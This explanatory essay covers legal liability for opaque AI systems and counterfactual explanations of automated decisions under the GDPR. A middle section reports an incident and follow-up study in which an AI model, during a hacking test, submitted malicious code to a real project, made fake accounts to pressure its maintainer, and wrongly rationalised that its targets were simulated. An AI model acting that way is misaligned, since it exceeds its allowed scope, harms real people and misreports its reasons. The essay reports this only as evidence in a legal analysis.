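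Under "conduct-nexus" tests, the court asks whether the defendant's conduct is connected to the claimant's loss. A person suing for fraud, for example, often has to show that they relied on the false statement. Suppose a fund that lets its own black-box model choose shares sues over false stories. It would have to prove that the stories affected the model's decision. An expert could test this by running the model again without the stories if the fund kept a copy from the day of the decision. Otherwise, the fund may lose because its own system is opaque, even if the defendant was dishonest.

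### The sliding scale

Bathaee rejects two obvious remedies. One is a legal minimum of transparency. He doubts that engineers could meet it, because networks may become harder to read as they improve. Regulators would also in effect choose designs, and might force a company to use a smaller network that performs worse. The cost of compliance would favour large firms. He does accept that the law might regulate how carefully companies design AI and what constraints they put on it.

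Bathaee also argues against strict liability for all harm from AI. He says it works by encouraging developers to take precautions and buy insurance, and that a developer who cannot predict the harm can do neither. This overstates the problem. An insurer needs to know roughly how often a system fails and how much damage results, not why it fails, although a new system has no record to estimate from. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to delay or limit the use of a system it doesn't understand, even if it can't identify a specific precaution. Bathaee's worry that a small firm may not survive one large judgment is more convincing.

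His own proposal adjusts the tests based on how closely people supervise the system and how transparent it is. The four cases in his table apply to the trading system as follows.

| | Transparent | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | Ordinary tests apply. A trader who approves an order and can see that it is a decoy intends the deception. | Relying on an opaque system is itself evidence of intent and foreseeability. The court asks why the trader approved orders that nobody could explain. |
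| Less supervision | Courts relax the tests and ask about negligence. Did the designer constrain and monitor a strategy that anyone could have read? | Liability is broad. The designer bears the risks of the system's opacity, even without foreseeing the crash. |

Bathaee's prose, unlike the table, divides autonomous systems by whether anyone supervises them, without considering transparency. The table is the better guide, because "autonomous but supervised" is hard to tell apart from plain supervision.

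The trading system is opaque and acts alone, which puts it in the bottom right-hand cell, so the investors would need evidence of negligence rather than intent. Where the reasons for the system's conduct matter, the designer would have to justify that conduct. For proximate cause, the court would ask whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of letting an opaque system act alone, rather than whether anyone could have predicted this particular crash. Bathaee suggests asking whether it was reasonable to let the program create its own tweets.

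Bathaee goes further for dangerous settings. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employers are not at fault, and he would apply that rule to autonomous AI in medical procedures or highly interconnected markets. He acknowledges that this would be "functionally equivalent to a strict liability regime". The trading system operates in such a market, so its designer would face nearly the liability that Bathaee rejected earlier in the paper. He argues that whoever deploys an unpredictable system should bear the risk, a good reason that would also support strict liability well beyond these settings.

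Bathaee and Scherer therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both would hold the maker of an uncertified, autonomous surgical robot liable without proof of fault. They differ over a certified surgical robot, for which Scherer's AIDA would require proof of negligence, and over an uncertified program that sorts holiday photographs, for which Bathaee would require that proof.

Replacing intent with negligence is easier to defend in a suit for damages than in a prosecution. Coscia argued that the spoofing law was too vague because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Ripple answered, in part, that the intent requirement limits prosecution to traders who meant to cancel when they placed the order. Without it, prosecutors could hardly distinguish a decoy from an ordinary cancelled order, and a careless designer could go to prison for a fraud that nobody intended.

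Some scholars would extend strict liability much further. *Just Strict Liability*, in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that handing certain tasks to machines, such as driving and facial recognition, fails the people affected even when doing so is reasonable, and that those who do it should compensate anyone harmed. Bathaee's point about precautions does not rebut this argument, because the argument rests on what the injured person is owed rather than on incentives.

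### Whether supervision solves the problem

Bathaee was most confident about supervised systems, which he thought existing tests could handle fairly well. Selbst (2020) disagrees in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, which considers tools that advise doctors, financial advisers and other professionals. People buy these tools to find patterns that humans miss, so users often cannot tell a mistake from an insight. If the trading system only recommended orders, a trader who rejected every surprising recommendation would lose the benefit of the system, while one who accepted them would sometimes approve a harmful order without being careless. Selbst concludes that injured people will regularly lose negligence cases, because errors become statistical certainties built into the technology instead of anyone's fault.

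Bathaee could reply that relying on an opaque tool may itself be negligent. That argument works against a trader who uses an untested system, but it is hard to call a doctor careless for following a tool that is right more often than doctors are. Selbst thinks legislation should at a minimum require AI to be interpretable and transparent, which is the remedy Bathaee rejected. If Bathaee is right that some systems cannot meet such a standard, Selbst's rule would keep those systems out of these professions. That may be acceptable in medicine, but less so where the opaque tool prevents many more injuries than it causes.

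A recent case suggests that juries may not put all the blame on a human supervisor. *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) was a wrongful-death suit under Florida's product liability law over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention and intervened. The jury found this unconvincing, according to *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026). One verdict does not bind other courts, and a product liability claim does not require proof of intent. Still, the case fits poorly with the top row of Bathaee's table, where the human's own decision matters most.

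### Agents without intentions

Other critics think Bathaee exaggerates how much the law depends on real mental states. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that courts already ascribe intentions to people and companies, or hold them to a standard of reasonable conduct whatever they were thinking. They would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would require the people who design and use it to take reasonable care. They argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used AI instead of a human agent. If the trading system's designer had hired a person who posted false stories to move prices, the designer would probably be held responsible.

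Ayres and Balkin give the example of a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. Under US law, a public figure suing for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A chatbot knows nothing in that sense, so Ayres and Balkin compare it to a defective product and ask whether its designers took care in choosing training data, testing, and filtering its output. A court could ask the same about the false retweets without finding out why the system chose them.

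They defend this approach by arguing that the law considers people's mental states partly to protect human liberty, for example so that fear of a lawsuit does not silence honest speakers, and that software has no liberty to protect. However, the software's designer does have liberty at stake. The argument supports making a company pay for what its program does, but it is much weaker as a reason to punish someone for fraud. Their presumption also covers only foreseeable consequences, so Bathaee's problem with causation remains.

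Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been a simple report of someone's thoughts, and that courts routinely infer or impute it. *Coscia* gives them some support, since Judge Ripple accepted that direct evidence of a mental state is usually difficult or impossible to obtain. However, the jury there inferred the intent of a man who had asked for decoys. With the trading system, a court would have to impute an intent that the designer may never have had. Civil courts do this regularly when they hold employers responsible for their staff.

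Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose evidence that a court could examine. They treat a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. They then map how developers, deployers, users and other AI systems contributed to the harm, so that a court can divide responsibility among the people and companies. For the trading system, an expert might test whether it withdraws orders more often when doing so moves the price, and whether the designer had blocked any unlawful strategies. Missing safeguards would be good evidence of negligence, but goal-directedness would be weaker evidence of intent, because a system can pursue profit single-mindedly without its designer wanting it to cheat.

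### Replaying what happened

Bathaee assumed that opacity would probably get worse. Models have grown, and Rane writes that after a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even its creators are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong. But few systems need to be strong black boxes in Bathaee's sense if investigators can get access to them. Anyone with a copy of a model and a record of its inputs can change one input, run the model again and see whether the result changes. Counterfactual explanations use the same idea. A firm that overwrites its model every night may therefore create a stronger black box than one that keeps copies of a more complicated network. Requiring firms to keep copies and records would avoid most of Bathaee's objections to transparency standards, because it would not dictate how anyone designs a model.

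An incident in July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reported that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

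In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. As in the original incident, the model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

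For a court, the replay is better evidence of what a model tends to do than of why it does it. This helps with foreseeability, because a company that deploys a similar model after October 2026 will find it hard to claim that nobody could have expected such behaviour. Rane would go further and judge creators by what proper testing would have told them, because they are best placed to discover these tendencies and currently have little incentive to look. That would also discourage companies from avoiding tests to plead ignorance later.

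The replay helps much less with basis intent. Modern language models can write out their reasoning, which Bathaee's trading system could not, but those reasons may be wrong or may not reflect what produced the decision. A court that accepted "I believed this was a simulation" at face value would be trusting the kind of statement that the researchers found unreliable. A replay of the trading system would also be limited because other traders reacted to its orders on the day of the crash, and an expert could only estimate how they would have reacted to different orders.

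Some of the most useful evidence requires no access to the model's reasoning. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, which was then its standard practice in such tests, though Anthropic notes that it no longer is. Investors suing over the trading system could similarly ask whether its designer deliberately gave it access to the Twitter account, and they could answer much of that question from the designer's own records.

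## Explaining an automated decision to the person it affects

The investors in Bathaee's example could hire experts and ask a court for the designer's records. Someone whose loan application a computer has turned down will seldom do either, because the loan isn't worth the expense. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that the lender give her a short statement instead. The lender would tell her that it refused the loan because she earns £30,000 a year and would have approved it if she had earned £45,000. JOLT published the final version in May 2018.

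They called such a statement a counterfactual explanation, meant to help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, and get a different result next time. If she earns £50,000, she can see that the lender has the wrong figure. If £30,000 is correct, she knows that a small pay rise won't be enough.

A counterfactual statement leaves out how the model works. Most research on explanation at the time tried to convey that with a simpler model that imitates the original for cases close to the applicant's. Wachter and colleagues compared this to pointing north for a driver who asks the direction. That is good enough for a short trip, but the road may double back, and a driver going a long way might do better to ignore the compass and find a main road. A simplified model may be accurate only for small changes, and an applicant cannot know how far to trust it. A counterfactual covers much less,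 but the lender has run that exact case through the original model.

### How the search works

A company trains a model by adjusting its weights until its predictions fit known cases. To find a counterfactual, a program leaves the weights alone and adjusts the applicant's data until the model gives the result she wanted. It looks for the altered data, x′, that make this sum as small as possible, and repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ:

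λ(f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The applicant's real data | An income of £30,000 |
| x′ | The altered data | An income of £45,000, once the search is finished |
| w | The model's weights, which stay fixed | The lender's existing model |
| f_w(x′) | The model's score for the altered data | The score at the new income |
| y′ | The score the applicant wanted | The lowest score that earns a loan |
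| d(x, x′) | The distance between the real and altered data | The size of the rise in income |
| λ | The weight given to reaching the wanted score | A number the program keeps raising |

The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises straying from the applicant's real circumstances. Suppose a simple lender uses income in thousands of pounds as its score, requires a score of 45, and counts each £10,000 of change as a distance of one. With λ at 0.001, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the program leaves the applicant's income at £30,000. It finds £40,000 when λ is 0.01, £44,500 when λ is 0.1 and £44,950 when λ is 1. The program stops when the score is close enough to the target. An applicant who earned £44,950 would still be £50 short, so the lender should round that figure up and run the model again before sending her an answer.

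When there are many inputs, the search can settle on a poor answer, so the authors ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The lender can offer the other results as alternatives.

Leaving the black box closed means that the applicant doesn't have to understand how the model works. The program that generates the explanation, however, works efficiently because it can calculate how the score responds to a slight change in each input. A lender can do this easily with its own neural network, but an outsider usually can't. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggested a software interface through which individuals or independent auditors could request explanations. The lender would also have to compute the explanation when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model.

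### Which changes count as small

The result depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Its inputs were the student's earlier grade average, score on the law school admission test (LSAT), and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for Black. They asked what would have to be different for each student to have an average predicted grade.

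If the program simply squares the differences and adds them up, one point of grade average counts as much as one point on the LSAT. A point is a large change in a grade average but a small one on the test, so the program tends to change the grades and may produce an average that no student could have. Scaling each variable by how much it varies among students keeps the grades realistic. The table shows the answers for a Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28.

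| Distance measure | Race can take any value | Race must be 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled squared differences | Grades 3.5, LSAT 39.8, race 0.4 | Grades 3.4, LSAT 33.4, race 0 |
| Scaled absolute differences | Grades 3.3, LSAT 34.4, race 0.1 | Grades 3.3, LSAT 33.5, race 0 |

A race of 0.4 describes nobody, which is why the authors also made the program choose between 0 and 1. They preferred the absolute differences, which left the student's grades alone. For each variable k, this measure divides the change by the median absolute deviation (MAD), and then adds up the results:

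d(x, x′) = sum over all k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

To find the MAD, the program takes the median, works out how far each person is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Suppose five loan applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000. The median is £30,000 and the distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £170,000, so the MAD is £10,000. A rise from £30,000 to £45,000 counts as 1.5 MADs. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about £69,000, almost entirely because of the one rich applicant, so the same rise would count as only about 0.2 standard deviations.

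Absolute differences also tend to produce shorter answers. Suppose an applicant needs ten more points, and each unit of income (after scaling) adds two points while each unit of savings adds one. Under squared differences, raising income by four units and savings by two gives a total of 4² + 2² = 20, while raising income alone by five gives 25, so the program, which picks the smaller total, changes both. Under absolute differences the totals are six and five, so it changes only income.

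The authors tested this on a harder problem, a model that used eight variables to give women of Pima heritage a diabetes risk score between 0 and 1. They looked for values that would give each woman a score of 0.5, keeping every variable within its range in the training data. One woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. Another would have needed a glucose level of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. These answers are easy to read but harder to use, because they don't include the woman's present levels and so don't show whether her insulin should be higher or lower. She also can't simply choose a new level.

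### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about certain automated decisions when they collect the data, or within a month if the data came from somebody else. Article 15 lets people ask for this information at any time. All three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

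None of these GDPR articles mentions an explanation of a decision. The phrase appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which can guide interpretation but isn't binding. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation. They noted that a notice sent before a decision can't give the reasons for it. Article 15 can apply after a decision, but it repeats the wording of the earlier articles, and European data protection authorities had interpreted it in their guidance as requiring general information. Wachter and colleagues also found no link in the text between receiving an explanation and contesting a decision.

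They thought this protection inadequate, partly because Article 22 covers only decisions made without human involvement. They proposed that organisations provide counterfactuals on request, whatever the outcome and whether or not a person was involved in the decision. They expected companies to have less reason to object because a counterfactual does not reveal source code or other people's data.

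Others read the same articles more broadly. Selbst and Julia Powles, for example, argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people exercise their rights, and that the GDPR therefore contains a right to explanation. An Amsterdam court took a similar view in 2021, when it required the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic of an automated decision under Article 15, read in light of Article 22 (cited in Mostowy, 2022).

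### The Court of Justice's ruling

The EU's highest court settled much of this disagreement in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it gave her even suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, but Vienna's city council declined to enforce the judgment, saying the company had already told her enough. CK challenged this in a second court, whose expert thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

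In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The court reasoned from the law's purpose that the information due under Article 15 must be good enough for people to use their rights under Article 22, because they can't effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Wachter and colleagues had found no such link between the two articles in the text. Their reading was reasonable in 2018, but it is no longer the law.

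The court was much closer to them on what an explanation should contain. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. However complex the system, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The court added that, for a credit score, the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

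A lender would be unwise to treat this as approval for giving an applicant a single sentence about £45,000. The court left the decision to the national judges, and a counterfactual includes only the data that the search changed. If the lender also used the applicant's age and address, she wouldn't learn that from the sentence. The lender would be safer giving her a list of the data it used, a plain account of how it used them and several counterfactuals.

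Trade secrets are no longer a complete defence either. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal one must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, much as AIDA would have required developers to give their source code to an agency. The authority or court then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

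This right still depends on Article 22, so it doesn't cover a decision in which a human plays a real part. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of those decisions. People significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can ask what the main elements of the decision were and what part the system played. According to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), systems that assess loan applications count as high-risk.

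It is less clear when people can use Article 86. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have kept its original date. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 doesn't yet apply to it.

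### Where counterfactuals mislead

A counterfactual is good evidence of what the model would have done with different data, but it is weaker as advice because people can rarely change one fact about their lives without changing others. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to twice her years in her current job, and requires a score of 55. An applicant who earns £30,000 after five years in her job scores 40, so the counterfactual is that she would have qualified with an income of £45,000. If she then moves to a new job at that salary, her years in the job fall to zero and she scores only 45.

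Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats variables as independent. They defended this partly by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to check for errors in their data. This is convincing, because a clerk who mistypes an applicant's income doesn't change how long she has been in her job. But it supports using counterfactuals to contest a decision much more than using them to plan a career. Wachter and colleagues also argued that lenders would find it extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. That is probably true of a full model, but the lender in the example would need only one rule, that changing jobs resets her years in the job to zero.

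Advice can also fail when the applicant exceeds the target. Mittelstadt gave an example in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Could Counterfactuals Explain Algorithmic Decisions Without Opening the Black Box?* (2018). A person refused a loan with an income of £30,000 might learn that £35,000 would have been enough, and reasonably assume that any higher income would be too. But a complicated model might still refuse her if she earned more than £40,000, because she had moved into a new tax bracket.

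The lender may also replace its model before she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggested that the lender could promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a certain time. This would make the advice far more valuable and give the lender a reason to check that it was sensible. But the lender would probably want to exclude applicants who had taken on large debts in the meantime, and each exclusion would lengthen the short statement.

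Most decisions have more than one correct counterfactual. Another student in the law school data had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. Under scaled squared differences, she needed a grade average of 2.9 and a test score of 34.1. Under absolute differences, she needed a test score of 34.9 and no change in her grades. The lender usually chooses the distance measure, and so influences which reason the person hears. It could favour answers about income over answers about postcode without lying. "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" recommended giving people a varied set of counterfactuals, but also expected reasonable limits on the number, to protect trade secrets and stop people gaming the system. It left the choice of distance measure and the contents of the set to future research.

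Discrimination is easy to miss for a similar reason. Under the final distance measure, the explanation for both Black students in the paper's table was that they would have had an average predicted grade if they had scored higher on the test and been white. That is strong evidence that the network used race. The explanations for the three white students, from the same network, did not mention race. Wachter and colleagues warned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant, and they thought large-scale statistics were a better way to find bias.

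A Black applicant can't change her race, so a lender trying to give practical advice might hold race fixed and tell her only what test score she needs. That advice would be more useful to her, but it would remove the evidence of discrimination. The lender could run the search both with race fixed and with race allowed to vary, then send her the practical advice along with a warning if changing her race would have affected the result.

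These experiments showed that a program can find short counterfactuals. They did not show that people understand them or get more loans by following them. To test the third aim fairly, researchers would give counterfactuals to only some rejected applicants and compare how many in each group later succeeded. They would also have to count the applicants who followed the advice and were refused again.

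### Adoption

Companies and regulators took up the idea quickly. The University of Oxford's *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* reports that Google built counterfactuals into its What-If Tool, released in September 2018, and later into its cloud services. It also lists IBM, Accenture, Vodafone South Africa and the drone insurer Flock as users. According to the same account, the article heavily influenced the British data protection regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions. European data protection authorities included the article in the recommended reading for their 2018 guidelines.

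Oxford wrote this account for a national assessment of British universities' research, so it had a reason to make the influence sound large. The What-If Tool also serves a different purpose from the letter to a rejected applicant. Google described it as a tool for developers, product managers, researchers and students to examine models. An engineer who uses it may well build a better model, but the applicant benefits directly only if the lender tells her the results.

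Free software has made counterfactuals easier to compute. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem, 2023) presents a package for the programming language Julia. For a lender whose model uses a few dozen numbers, the difficulty of computing a counterfactual is therefore a poor excuse for not providing one.

Image classifications are harder to explain with counterfactuals. Researchers were already using almost the same search, called "adversarial perturbation", to fool image classifiers. They look for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a different label, and often find one that people can barely see. An explanation made up of imperceptible changes to thousands of pixels is no use to anybody. Wachter and colleagues thought the altered images fall slightly outside the range of real ones, and concluded that counterfactuals weren't yet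 reliable for such data.

Language models that read written applications raise a similar problem. The smallest change that reverses a refusal might be an odd choice of word rather than a fact about the applicant. An earlier method by David Martens and Foster Provost looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier labelling a website "adult", but deleting words from a loan application may leave nonsense. A lender could instead ask the language model what would have changed its decision and get a fluent answer. That answer might be wrong, so the lender would still have to change the fact the model named and run the application through the model again.
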